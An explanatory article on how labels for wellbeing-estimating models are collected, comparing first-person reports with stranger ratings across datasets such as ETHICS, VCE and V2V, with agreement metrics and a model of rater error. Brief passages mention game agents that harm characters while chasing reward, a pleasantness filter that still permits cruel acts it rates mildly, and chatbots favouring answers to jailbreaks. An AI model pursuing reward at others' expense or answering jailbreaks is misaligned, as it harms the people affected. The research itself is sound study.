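# Annotator ratings and first-person reports as training labels for models that estimate wellbeing

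## What a wellbeing estimator is and where its labels come from

A wellbeing estimator is a machine-learning model that takes a written description, video or other record of a situation and outputs a score for how good or bad the situation is for the person in it. Researchers train the model on examples, each with a label giving the answer it should learn to produce. Since no instrument measures how good a situation is for someone, each label begins as a person's answer to a question. That person may have lived through the situation, but is more often a paid stranger who has read about it or watched it.

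An early example is ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 text examples about morality, released with *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). For one part of the dataset, online workers ranked short scenarios from most to least pleasant, and models learned to give each scenario a number, with higher numbers for the scenarios that workers preferred. The numbers have no unit or natural zero, so they are meaningful only when compared with each other. For example, one model, built on the 2019 language model RoBERTa-large, gave 6.3 to a mother's promise of $10 today and 4.8 to a promise of the same amount next month.

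### What the scores are for

The ETHICS paper proposes several uses for a model of how much people generally like different states of the world. Such a model could help a system interpret vague commands, keep a chatbot from producing needlessly repugnant text, or restrain an agent that would otherwise pursue its reward by any means.

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested the last of these in 25 text adventure games. Their agent chooses each command by its Q-value, an estimate of its long-run reward. A pleasantness model from ETHICS scored each candidate command, and the method subtracted 10 from the Q-value of any command that scored below a fixed threshold, which in practice bans the command. The pleasantness model allowed more wrongdoing overall than a model of commonsense morality in the same role (2.44 against 1.90 on the games' immorality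 measure, where the unguided agent scored 3.13), but less of the most serious kind (0.040 against 0.054). Because the estimator's scores determine which commands are banned, the agent remains free to commit a cruel act that the estimator rates as mildly pleasant.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, steered game-playing agents without retraining them. They trained classifiers on human annotations of game scenes, including one for "disutility", the extent to which an agent's actions reduce the wellbeing of other characters. They blended the agent's action probabilities with probabilities derived from the classifiers. With equal weight on each, disutility fell from about 177 to 102, on a scale where random play scores 100, but the steered agents earned about half as many game points. The labels had to come from outside annotators because the characters are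 fictional and could not report their own wellbeing.

Recommender systems differ because the person whose wellbeing matters is the viewer. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube moved around 2011–2012 from optimising clicks to optimising watch time and session length. One explanation is that clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails; another is that longer sessions bring in more advertising. It is unsettled whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they later wish they had skipped. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) compared 13 recommenders and found that systems with competitive engagement scores did little better than random selection on the depth of the videos they recommended. Depth is not wellbeing, but the finding shows that engagement scores can miss other qualities of a video.

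In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating how a video would affect viewers from its content, since videos can also hold attention by provoking envy or anger. They published two video datasets for this purpose but discouraged deploying products based on the annotations, which don't account for a viewer's culture or personality. They also recognized that a good predictor of emotional response could help someone make content more addictive.

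### One date, four questions

ETHICS contains two versions of a first date. In one, the mother insists that her child text her during the date; in the other, she insists on coming along. The workers ranked the texting version as more pleasant. Someone who wanted to label the other version from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant) could ask at least four different questions to get that label.

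The most direct way to label how someone felt on a date is to ask them. Their answer is a first-person report, a person's statement about their own experience. *Measuring Emotions in the COVID-19 Real World Worry Dataset* (Kleinberg, van der Vegt and Mozes, 2020) collected such reports from 2,500 UK residents during the April 2020 lockdown. Participants rated their worry and eight emotions on nine-point scales and then wrote about how they felt, so each text came with its author's own ratings.

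Labels can also come from asking a stranger how a typical person would feel. The answer is a third-party rating, which is someone else's judgment of how the situation is, or would be, for the person in it. ETHICS used this method, with instructions to rank scenarios from the perspective of a typical person from the US. It may have had no other option, because workers wrote the scenarios to order and the events in them may never have happened.

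A stranger can also rate how the story makes *them* feel, and may laugh at an evening that was miserable to live through. This own-reaction rating is a first-person report about reading or watching, but at best third-party evidence about the people shown. Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), the larger of the two video datasets from Mazeika and colleagues, consists of such ratings. Workers chose from 27 emotions those that captured how each video made them feel. Viewers' feelings are close to the right thing for a recommender to estimate, but may be badly wrong for an agent that must avoid hurting the people in the video.

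Finally, a rater can predict what other raters would say. A rater who finds the mother charming should still answer "unpleasant" if most people would. In the smaller dataset, Video to Valence (V2V), Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged which of two videos other workers on the platform would find more pleasant. The instructions also let unsure workers use their own preference or imagine standing beside the person with the camera, so a single V2V label can mix answers to several questions.

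The scores in this table are invented, but none of them is far-fetched.

| Question | Who answers | Whose feeling or opinion it concerns | Possible answer (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did you feel? | The person on the date | Their own, on the date | 6: awkward at first, then the mother and the date got on |
| How would a typical person feel? | A stranger | An imagined typical person's | 2: humiliating |
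| How do you feel on reading this? | A stranger | The stranger's own, while reading | 7: very funny |
| What would other raters say? | A stranger | The other raters' | 2: they will call it humiliating |

The two strangers who answer 2 agree perfectly with each other, and both are four points away from the person who was there.

### What counts as the right answer

Ground truth is the answer that a model's builders treat as correct and use to mark its outputs. In practice, people often use the term for whatever labels a dataset contains. Kleinberg and colleagues object to this and call third-person annotation of emotion a "pseudo ground truth". They want to know whether the person who wrote a tweet felt pessimistic, but a rater can only judge whether the tweet sounds pessimistic. They argue that ground truth in its strictest sense would require an experiment that assigns people at random to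 good and bad experiences, and that self-reports are the workable substitute. People can misremember or misstate what they felt, and the gap between what someone experienced and what they reported is report error.

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) accept outside labels for tasks with an objective answer, such as finding the names in a text, and for tasks that depend partly on how others perceive the text, such as detecting toxic comments. They doubt outside labels for *private states*, meaning emotions, opinions and other inner experiences, where the annotator has to infer something that the text may not show.

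Researchers commonly describe emotional experience along two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and activation is how calm or excited it is. Panic and delight are both high in activation, but panic is unpleasant and delight is pleasant. Boredom is unpleasant and low in activation. A wellbeing estimator mainly estimates valence. This choice assumes that wellbeing depends especially on pleasure and pain, a view the ETHICS paper traces to Bentham. Someone who thinks a good life also includes achievement or friendship will regard a valence score as a partial measure of wellbeing.

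It also matters when a person answers. Momentary feeling is what someone feels as they answer, or close to it. Remembered feeling is what they later say it was like. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) point out in *What You Feel Is Not What They See* that speech datasets contain both. Speakers in MuSE rated themselves straight after each monologue of about two minutes. Speakers in IEMOCAP rated themselves while watching recordings, which made them partly observers. The person on the date might answer 2 while the mother is ordering dessert and 8 ten years later, when the evening has become a family joke. Overall life satisfaction is a judgment of one's life as a whole, and one awkward dinner should hardly change it. ETHICS and V2V contain rankings of single scenes, so they don't measure life satisfaction.

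### Why outsiders supply most of the labels

Cost partly determines where labels come from. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from the people who had lived them, and had outside readers label half of the accounts as well. A first-person annotation cost £4.20 and a third-person one £1.68. Comparing these prices makes outside labels look a little too cheap, because the first-person participants also had to provide the story. Each story also had five outside readers, which brought the cost of its outside labels to £8.40.

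The availability of labels probably matters more than their price. Any number of people can rate an old video or a post by an unknown author at any time, but only the person in the video or the author of the post can report how they felt, and that person may be unreachable, dead or fictional. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two audio datasets in which speakers had rated their own valence and activation.

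The cheaper labels record strangers' ideas of a typical person, their own reactions, or their guesses about one another. The practical question is whether a model trained on these labels will produce scores that match what the people in the situations would have reported about themselves.

### Measures of agreement

Testing this requires a measure of how well two sets of labels agree. Researchers use several measures, which can give very different impressions of the same data. For labels on a scale, suppose three people report 2, 4 and 6 for their evenings, and raters give the same evenings 4, 5 and 6.

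Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is 1 because the raters put the evenings in the right order with even spacing. Rating the worst evening two points too high did not lower it.

The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) does take notice. It is 1 only if the scores are identical, and differences in average level or in spread pull it down:

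CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of reports + variance of ratings + squared difference of the means)

The CCC for the three evenings is 0.62. A CCC of 0 means no agreement, and a negative value means the two sets of scores tend to move in opposite directions.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, regardless of direction. The raters are off by 2, 1 and 0, so their error is 1 point. A small error can look impressive, so it needs to be compared with the error from guessing the same score for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues predicted people's self-rated worry from their longer texts with an error of 1.26 points on the nine-point scale. But most participants were fairly worried, and a similar model that used the same people's tweet-length texts was off by only 1.38 points, even though it explained none of the variation between people.

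Other datasets hold categories instead of scores: the author of a post ticks "sadness" or leaves it blank, and a rater does the same. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If an author and a rater each mark half of 100 posts as sad, they would be expected to agree on 50 posts by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

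F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the rater's ticks that match the author's, and recall, the share of the author's ticks that the rater found. If the author ticks sadness on 10 posts and the rater ticks it on 8, of which 6 match, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. Unlike kappa, F1 does not correct for chance agreement. If the author ticks joy on 90 of 100 posts and the rater ticks it on all 100, F1 is 0.95 but kappa is 0. It therefore helps to have both measures, which Li and colleagues report.

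To score a model on a dataset of rankings, such as ETHICS or V2V, we need only the share of pairs that the model puts in the same order as the labels. Random guessing would score 50% on average.

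## Deciding whose experience the estimator should predict

The builders of a wellbeing estimator have to choose what it should predict before they collect labels, because labels that suit one target can be useless for another. Suppose a hundred people each go on a first date that their mother also attends, then rate it from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good). The estimator could predict the average of their ratings, the spread, or one particular person's rating.

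### The average, the spread and the individual

The average report is the natural target when the input describes the situation but not the person. The "typical person from the US" in the ETHICS instructions is close to this average but can differ from it. If 60 of 100 people in the same situation report 7 and 40 report 1, the average is 4.6, but a rater who pictures a typical person may well answer 7.

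An average also depends on the population it is taken over. Most people who skydive chose to, so their reports probably average higher than those of a random sample of people made to jump would. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that data show the outcome of the option someone chose, but not what would have happened under another option. This matters little if a recommender is showing skydiving videos to skydivers, but a lot if an agent is deciding whether to book a jump for someone who has never asked for one.

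The spread of responses matters when a few very bad experiences should count against a situation that most people enjoy. Mazeika and colleagues made the distribution of viewers' responses the target for VCE, and collected 12 to 15 annotations per video to estimate it. The labels for one video include amusement (79%), awkwardness (14%) and empathic pain (7%). But their accuracy measure counts a prediction as correct if the model's top emotion is among the video's three strongest, so a model can score well without predicting the empathic pain.

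Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained models to predict a distribution of possible scores for each chatbot response instead of a single score. Penalising responses with widely spread scores made the models much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training). A similar penalty in a wellbeing estimator could steer an agent away from acts that most people like but a few find unbearable.

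Ratings of how a typical person would feel can't show how much people's experiences vary. If every rater answered perfectly, they would all give the same number, however much the experiences of people on such dates differed. To capture that variation, raters would have to answer a different question, such as what share of people would have a bad time.

Predicting one person's experience requires information about that person and labels that reflect how the person differs from others in the same situation. A recommender needs this kind of prediction because it serves one viewer at a time.

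### How theories of wellbeing change the right label

Whichever target a builder chooses, someone has to define a good experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains that on a hedonist theory, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain, and that Bentham measured both by their intensity and duration. On this view, the right label for the date is the sum of how the evening felt from beginning to end, so ten mortifying minutes followed by two pleasant hours should score well.

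*Is ETHICS about ethics?* (Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, 2024) objects that ETHICS uses pleasantness to test knowledge of utilitarianism, although utilitarians need not be hedonists. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and colleagues, 2024) says that a single score may miss long-term effects. A hedonist would care about those effects too, as later pleasures and pains, but a rater who reads one sentence about a scene has little chance of including them.

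Life-satisfaction theories instead define wellbeing by how people judge their lives as a whole. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that these theories are a type of desire theory, which holds that wellbeing is getting what one wants. On a life-satisfaction theory, the right label for an event would be the change it makes to the person's judgment of their life, which can give odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer patient who is more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis because he now puts more weight on gratitude and fortitude. An estimator trained on his satisfaction ratings would score the diagnosis as good for him, even though he may still believe that he is worse off.

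The choice affects ordinary cases as well. In a global survey that the entry cites, household income correlated at 0.44 with people's life evaluations but only 0.17 with positive feelings. An estimator trained on life evaluations would probably score a pay rise higher than one trained on feelings would.

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. The *Happiness* entry describes Ned, a happy man whose wife and friends secretly hate him. A hedonist can accept Ned's report of a 9. Someone who counts friendship as a good in itself would choose a lower number, and an outsider who knows the secret could label Ned's situation better than he can. First-person reports are therefore the natural standard for a hedonist, but only one source of evidence for an objective-list theorist. The datasets described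 so far mostly ask about feelings, so a hedonist reading suits them best.

### A model of reports and ratings

Let W be how pleasant the experience is for the person who has it. Let x be what the rater or the model sees, perhaps two sentences about a date. Many people could have an experience that fits the same x, and m(x) is the average of W across them. We can then write the two kinds of label as:

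report = W + report error

rating = m(x) + b(x) + noise

A rater who sees only x has no access to W, so the best possible rating is m(x). The term b(x) is shared rater error. If most strangers think the mother ruins the evening more than she does, b(x) is negative for that scene. The noise is error specific to one rater on one occasion, and it averages out across many raters.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide labels in a similar way, but split the noise into an annotator's stable tendencies and momentary lapses, such as those caused by fatigue. In their model, as in this one, the true value and the shared error both belong to the item. Ratings reveal only the sum of the two, so agreement among raters cannot show that the shared error, b(x), is small. When they applied the single-truth version of their model to a real dataset, they counted any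 label that departed from the consensus as an error, so a mistake that every annotator made would be counted as true.

Raters may also have information that the model lacks. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a social worker who learns things by phone that aren't recorded in the model's data. Similarly, if raters watched a video with sound but the model received only a transcript, the model could learn only their average rating across all the videos that fit the transcript. ETHICS assumes that each text contains everything relevant. When Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin relabelled 100 of its pleasantness pairs, they judged that 17% needed more context, and they disagreed with the workers' ranking in 19%. Although they are philosophers, they are outsiders to the scenes, so we can't tell from the disagreement which ranking the people in the scenes would have given.

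The next step is to see what a model learns from each kind of label. A common way to train a model is to minimise its squared error, the average squared distance between its scores and the labels. Take all the training examples with the same x. The model has to give them a single score, f, and its squared error on them is:

average of (label − f)² = variance of the labels + (average label − f)²

The model can't change the variance of the labels, so it minimizes squared error by predicting the average label for each description. If two people report 2 and 8 for the same description, a score of 5 has a mean squared error of 9, while a score of 8 has one of 18.

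With enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, training therefore leads to the average label at each x:

- With reports, this is m(x) plus the average report error at x. If report error averages to zero at every x, it is m(x).
- With ratings, it is m(x) + b(x), because only the noise averages to zero.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when a model's input omits something that affects the labels, such as who gave them, squared-error training converges to the average label over the missing variable.

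The condition on reports is strict because a model can learn errors even if they cancel across the dataset. For example, if people exaggerate how much they enjoyed weddings and play down how much they enjoyed office parties, the model will learn both errors. How often report error depends on the situation in this way is an empirical question.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) show in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* that in linear regression, label error that is uncorrelated with the inputs and with the true outcome leaves the expected solution unchanged. Correlated error generally shifts the solution, which adds to the squared error of the predictions. In one of their examples, a model trained with diagnoses as labels for diabetes underestimates the risk for uninsured people, because those with diabetes are less likely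 to have been diagnosed. Similarly, if raters rated every scene set in a hospital too low, a wellbeing estimator trained on their ratings would learn to do the same.

Giving the model more inputs can even make this worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which removing a factor from a model trained on substitute labels is guaranteed to improve its predictions of the true outcome. For example, among otherwise similar dinners, people who eat alone might enjoy themselves slightly more, while raters assume they are lonely. Leaving the number of diners out of the model's inputs would then keep it from learning the raters' mistake.

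### Nine raters against five reports

An example shows how much shared rater error can matter. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any dataset. On a scale from 0 to 10, reports from different people in the same situation have a standard deviation of 2, which includes both real differences between the people and report error. Each rater's individual noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, and shared rater error is 0.8. Report error averages to zero. The goal is to estimate m(x) for one situation from n labels, and the typical (root-mean-square) errors are:

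error of n reports = 2 / √n

error of n ratings = √(0.8² + 1.5² / n)

| Number of labels | Error using ratings | Error using reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0 |

A single rating is better than a single report, because the person reporting may be unusual, while the rater is trying to describe the average. With three or more labels, reports are better. Five reports are better than nine ratings, and seven are better than any number of ratings, because the error of ratings never falls below 0.8.

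Ratings are cheaper, though. At the prices per label that Sun and colleagues paid, nine ratings would cost about £15 and five reports £21. With these illustrative errors, ratings would be the better choice for budgets up to about £20 per situation, and reports would be better above that.

The result depends heavily on the size of the shared error. If it were 0.3 instead of 0.8, nine ratings would have an error of 0.58, and it would take 12 reports to do better. If it were 1.5, two reports would beat any number of ratings. Researchers who have only ratings can estimate the noise from how much the raters disagree, but they need first-person reports to estimate the shared error.

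A model can average across similar situations as it trains, so it doesn't need five reports on one situation, which may be impractical to collect because most private events happen to one person. If a thousand people each report on a different date, and the dates are alike in every way that matters, the average of their reports will be within about 0.06 of m(x). A thousand ratings of the same dates would still be off by 0.8 if the raters made the same mistake about all of them. If the raters' mistakes varied in ways unrelated to the model's input, they would average out too.

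### What a perfect average leaves unpredicted

Suppose that training succeeds completely and the estimator outputs m(x) for every situation. It will still be wrong about most individuals, because the variation in W has two parts:

variance of W = variance of m(x) between situations + average variance of W within a situation

The estimator can predict only the first part, the variation between the averages for different situations. In the example, suppose that these averages also have a standard deviation of 2, and that people report without error. Each part of the variance is then 4, so a perfect estimator of the average explains half of the variation in people's experiences. Its predictions correlate at 0.71 with people's reports and are typically off by 2 points.

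This also makes shared rater error hard to see. Compared with individual reports, an estimator that learned m(x) + b(x) from ratings would be off by √(2² + 0.8²), or about 2.15 points. A perfect estimator would be off by 2 points, so the difference is small, even though the first estimator gets the average wrong by 0.8 in every situation. To check how well an estimator predicts the average, a builder has to compare its estimates with average reports for each situation.

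An estimator can predict more of the variation between people only if its input includes more information about them. If x includes the fact that the person on the date finds their mother hilarious, fewer people fit the description and m(x) moves closer to this person's W. Adding age, culture, tastes and past reports moves the prediction further from the average person's experience and closer to the individual's. If part of the spread in reports is random error, these details can't predict that part.

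Chew and colleagues propose a test of whether annotators' labels reflect one truth or several. Annotators judge whether each other's labels are valid. If their verdicts vary mostly from item to item, some items are hard and a single truth is plausible. If the verdicts depend mostly on who gave the label and who is judging it, the annotators probably have stable but different views. The test would suit VCE, where the annotators are the viewers whose feelings the estimator should predict. For ratings of other people, it would show whether strangers hold different opinions about the date, but not whether the people on such dates have different experiences. To learn that, we need reports from several people in similar situations.

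### What rankings leave open

Hendrycks and colleagues chose rankings over scores for ETHICS partly because they expected workers to struggle to separate similarly good scenarios on a coarse numeric scale. They also note that utilities are defined only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add any constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Rankings alone leave the utilities even less determined. If three evenings are ranked from worst to best, scores of 2, 5 and 6 fit the ranking, and so do −50, −3 and 1.

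Without a zero point, we can't tell whether the worst evening was bad or just less good than the others. The text-game agent avoided commands below a fixed pleasantness threshold, which rankings could not have provided.

We can't weigh one person's gain against another's loss without a shared unit. If Ann would rather stay in and Ben would rather go out, their rankings don't show who would mind more about giving way. The average m(x) also needs a shared unit, because adding up people's experiences makes sense only if a point means the same for each of them.

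Pooled rankings can also order situations differently from their average ratings. Suppose everyone would rate a quiet dinner 6, while 60% of people would rate a surprise party 7 and 40% would rate it 1. The dinner has the higher average, 6 against 4.6, but if each person says which they would prefer, the party wins 60% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method for learning scores from such comparisons orders options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. The Borda count reflects how many people prefer an option but doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. V2V's question about other workers' preferences may encourage workers to do the same kind of headcount when they label the data, before training begins.

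Ranking experiences accurately doesn't establish how much more pleasant one is than another. Freire and colleagues took a 2022 OpenAI text model's numerical representations of ETHICS scenarios and found the single direction in which they varied most. They used the workers' labels only to decide which end was more pleasant and where to set a threshold for comparisons. The resulting score ordered 73.9% of pairs correctly, close to the 74.6% achieved by an older model trained on the full set of pleasantness labels. But the spacing between scores came from how the text model represents language, so a gap of one unit had no established relation to an amount of pleasure.

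Scores from 0 to 10 help only if people use the scale in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares self-reports to bad thermometers, which may correctly show that Minnesota is colder than Florida while getting both temperatures wrong. Even the ranking is unreliable if two groups' reports err in different directions. French people might report less happiness than Americans because they describe their lives less positively, even if their lives are just as pleasant.

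## Collecting third-party ratings of pleasantness

ETHICS and V2V avoid differences in how people use a numeric scale by asking raters only which of two situations is more pleasant. The researchers still have to decide how to word the question, how much to show the raters and which answers to keep, and each of these decisions changes what the labels mean.

### Writing and re-ranking scenarios for ETHICS

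In spring 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write the scenarios. Workers first had to pass a test. One of its worked examples ranks four things that could happen while someone plays a computer game, from best to worst: their cat sleeps on their lap, walks on the keyboard, scratches their hand, or spills coffee on the computer. In another question, workers had to judge a ranking of what a mother might find when she checks on her teenage son, who needs to improve his grades. The ranking was from the mother's point of view, so finding him studying came above finding him playing a video game, even if he would rather play.

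Workers who passed wrote pairs of similarly worded first-person scenarios, one of which had to be clearly more pleasant for the main character. The difference was supposed to be subtle and realistic, without giveaways such as $10 in one scenario and $100 in the other. Under the instructions, "pleasant" covered things like solving a problem, finishing a novel and helping a friend, as well as massages and good food. A worker could easily take this to include achievement itself, not just the feeling that comes with it.

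The writer of each pair invented both scenarios, intending one to be better. The first label therefore records that intention rather than a judgment about an existing situation.

Seven other workers then re-ranked each pair of neighbouring scenarios in a set, which they saw in random order. The researchers kept a set if a majority agreed with all of its neighbouring comparisons. This left about 23,000 pairs: 13,738 for training, 4,808 for testing and 4,272 for a "hard" test made up of examples on which two small language models did worst. Because writers were told to avoid controversial comparisons and the checkers could vote out any that remained, the dataset contains few situations on which people disagree.

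### Turning comparisons into scores

A label in ETHICS records only that scenario s₁ is more pleasant than scenario s₂. To get a score U for each scenario, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to minimise a ranking loss, which is a penalty for each pair that depends on the difference between the two scores:

loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the model's probability that s₁ is the more pleasant scenario. Suppose a model gives 3 to the date on which the mother insists on texts and 1 to the date on which she comes along. The difference is 2, so σ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores were reversed, σ would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. Training raises the score of the better scenario and lowers the score of the worse one, with the largest adjustments when the model strongly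 favours the wrong scenario. Because the model scores each scenario separately, after training it can also score a new scenario on its own, without a comparison.

If the dataset included every vote, the size of the difference would partly reflect how the raters split. Suppose 70% of raters preferred the texting date. The average loss over their votes would be lowest when σ is 0.70, which means a difference of 0.85. But ETHICS has one label per pair, so a vote of four to three produces the same label as a vote of seven to nil. When all the labels for a pair favour the same scenario, a larger difference in its favour always lowers the loss. The final difference then depends on the other pairs, the model and the length of training, not on how much more pleasant one scenario is.

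Some of the resulting scores are strange. The RoBERTa-large model gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. It gave 0.2 to a cup that is half full and −1.7 to one that is half empty. The writers' instructions may partly explain the mistake about money. Writers had to avoid pairs that differed only in an amount, so the model had few examples showing that more money is better.

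The best model of 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, ordered 81.9% of the ordinary test pairs correctly and 67.4% of the hard pairs. BERT-large scored 74.6% and 49.1%. Scores on the hard pairs can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers selected pairs that similar models got wrong. Freire and colleagues later reached 81.8% on the ordinary pairs without retraining a language model, by fitting a simple classifier to 300 directions in its representations of the scenarios. They also cite a 2023 result of 88% for GPT-4 on "the ETHICS dataset", which may cover more than the pleasantness pairs. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well current models perform.

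### Collecting reactions to videos

For VCE, Mazeika and colleagues gathered 61,046 videos, averaging about 14 seconds, from parts of Reddit and Instagram that they expected to provoke emotion. Their sources ranged from the hashtag "adorablevideos" to a forum called "HadToHurt". They removed the sound because they wanted to study reactions to the events in a video, not its music. The labels therefore describe reactions to silent videos, while many of a recommender's users would hear the sound.

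About 13 workers rated each video. They chose from 27 emotions and set a slider from 1 to 10 to show how strongly they felt each one they chose. The slider started at 10, so a worker who hurried and left it there would report every chosen emotion at full strength. Anyone who selected amusement also had to select a second emotion, on the grounds that most internet videos are somewhat amusing, so workers could not label a video as only amusing. For the video that 79% of workers found amusing, some may have reported surprise or awkwardness only because the form required a second emotion.

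One question on the qualification test asked what a person might feel after seeing someone stub their toe, and the correct answer was empathic pain. The researchers wanted to check that workers were paying attention and understood the terms, but the question may also have suggested to them that some reactions are more acceptable than others.

The best model on VCE, VideoMAE, picked one of a video's three strongest emotions 68.9% of the time. Always answering "amusement" would have been right 35.7% of the time.

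### Collecting comparisons for V2V

V2V contains 26,670 of the VCE videos. Workers saw the videos in pairs and predicted which video in each pair other workers would find more pleasant. They chose one of four answers, ranging from strongly preferring the first video to strongly preferring the second, and could skip one pair per task. The researchers collected six votes on each pair and stopped if the workers already disagreed a lot. Otherwise, they collected three more votes and kept the pair if at least eight of the nine workers agreed.

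Mazeika and colleagues describe both VCE and V2V as annotated with "subjective self-reports" in a table comparing them with earlier datasets. This is accurate for VCE, where workers report their own feelings about watching a video, but workers who answer V2V's main question report a belief about other people. A builder who took the description at face value might use V2V to check an estimator trained on outside ratings, which would only compare one set of outside ratings with another.

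The suggestion that workers imagine standing beside the person with the camera can also conflict with V2V's main question, which was about watching. For example, a worker might be thrilled to watch a video of a car narrowly missing a pedestrian but terrified if they were there.

The V2V models use the same ranking loss as ETHICS. The best of them, a version of the video model STAM, ordered 86.7% of test pairs correctly when it had first been trained to recognise human actions, and 63.4% without that training. It also ordered 44.6% of lists of three or four videos entirely correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing.

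The length of the lists doesn't explain the whole drop. Ordering four videos involves three comparisons between neighbours. If the model got each comparison wrong 13.3% of the time, at most 40% of the lists would contain a mistake, so at least 60% would be correct. The comparisons in the lists must therefore have been harder than average. An estimator choosing the best of several options may do much worse than one would predict from its accuracy on pairs.

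### Predicting the rankings from felt emotions

Since every V2V video is also in VCE, Mazeika and colleagues could test whether the emotions viewers felt predict which video other workers would judge more pleasant. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each emotion a weight and adds up the results. It ordered 89.6% of the test pairs correctly using all 27 emotions, but only 51%, close to guessing, using joy alone.

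The researchers conclude from the second result that the presence of positive emotion isn't enough to predict finer differences in pleasantness. But joy is a poor stand-in for positive emotion in general. A waterfall may produce awe and calmness, and a sleeping kitten may produce adoration, without much joy. The full regression gave high weights to pleasant emotions and low weights to unpleasant ones, so it also measures how positive the viewers' feelings were, and it predicted pleasantness well.

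The 89.6% probably overstates how closely the two kinds of label agree. The researchers chose many of the V2V pairs because their VCE labels were far apart, which made the regression's task easier, and they dropped pairs on which workers disagreed. The emotion labels would probably be less useful for predicting which of two videos is more pleasant when both leave people feeling much the same.

Even so, the result suggests that on clear-cut pairs, viewers' own feelings and their expectations of what others will prefer produce much the same ranking. Either question might therefore be adequate for a recommender. The result doesn't help with estimating how the people in the videos feel, because both sets of labels come from the audience. Suppose viewers laugh at a video of a skateboarder's fall and correctly guess that others will enjoy it too. The regression would predict the ranking correctly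 even if the skateboarder had broken a wrist.

### Wording the question

Asking raters to predict other people's answers makes them agree more, whether or not it makes them more accurate about the people in the situation. Raters who would hate a surprise party will still give the majority's answer if they know that most people would enjoy it. V2V's workers also had reason to follow the majority because the researchers monitored how often workers agreed and dropped those who seemed to be answering at random.

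Measured agreement can be very low when each rater instead applies their own standard. *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, has 19,529 examples in its utilitarianism category. Workers wrote pairs of similar situations and labelled the one with greater wellbeing in each pair. For example, dry air that helps a futon dry is better than dry air that makes someone thirsty. Three or four other workers then checked whether each label was appropriate, and the researchers dropped examples on which the checkers were evenly split. The kappa for agreement among the checkers was 0.18, compared with 0.59 to 0.78 in the dataset's other categories. Takeshita and Rzepka think this is because the checkers judged by their personal conceptions of wellbeing.

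That explanation is plausible, but a low kappa can also occur when people usually agree. If each checker accepted 90% of the labels, two checkers would agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.18 would mean they actually agreed about 85% of the time. Kappa alone can't distinguish this case from frequent disagreement. The labels can't be close to random, because GPT-4o matched 93.4% of a sample of 1,000 after seeing eight examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini matched only 59.7%.

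Researchers can also reuse ratings with a different question from the one the raters answered. *Where Paths Split* (2026) uses the ETHICS training pairs to study the inner workings of language models, and asks the models which situation is more pleasant "from a utilitarian perspective". A utilitarian cares about everyone's wellbeing, but the ETHICS workers judged only how pleasant a scenario was for its main character. In the example of the mother and her teenage son, a utilitarian would also count the son's evening. A model could therefore answer the utilitarian question correctly and still disagree with the workers' label.

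If ratings will stand in for first-person reports, it makes sense to ask raters to predict those reports. For a date, a builder could ask, "If we asked this person at the end of the evening how pleasant it was, from 1 to 9, what would they say?" This question specifies whose experience matters, when the person would answer and on what scale, so the builder can compare the ratings directly with real reports.

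### Comparing pairs or rating on a scale

Mazeika and colleagues prefer pairwise comparisons because they argue that people rank pairs more consistently than they use Likert scales (fixed steps such as 1 to 5). Workers agreed much more often on V2V's rankings than on VCE's emotions. But V2V workers chose between two videos and were asked to predict the majority's answer, while VCE workers chose among 27 emotions. The result therefore doesn't show that pairs would produce more agreement than a simple pleasantness scale if the question were otherwise the same.

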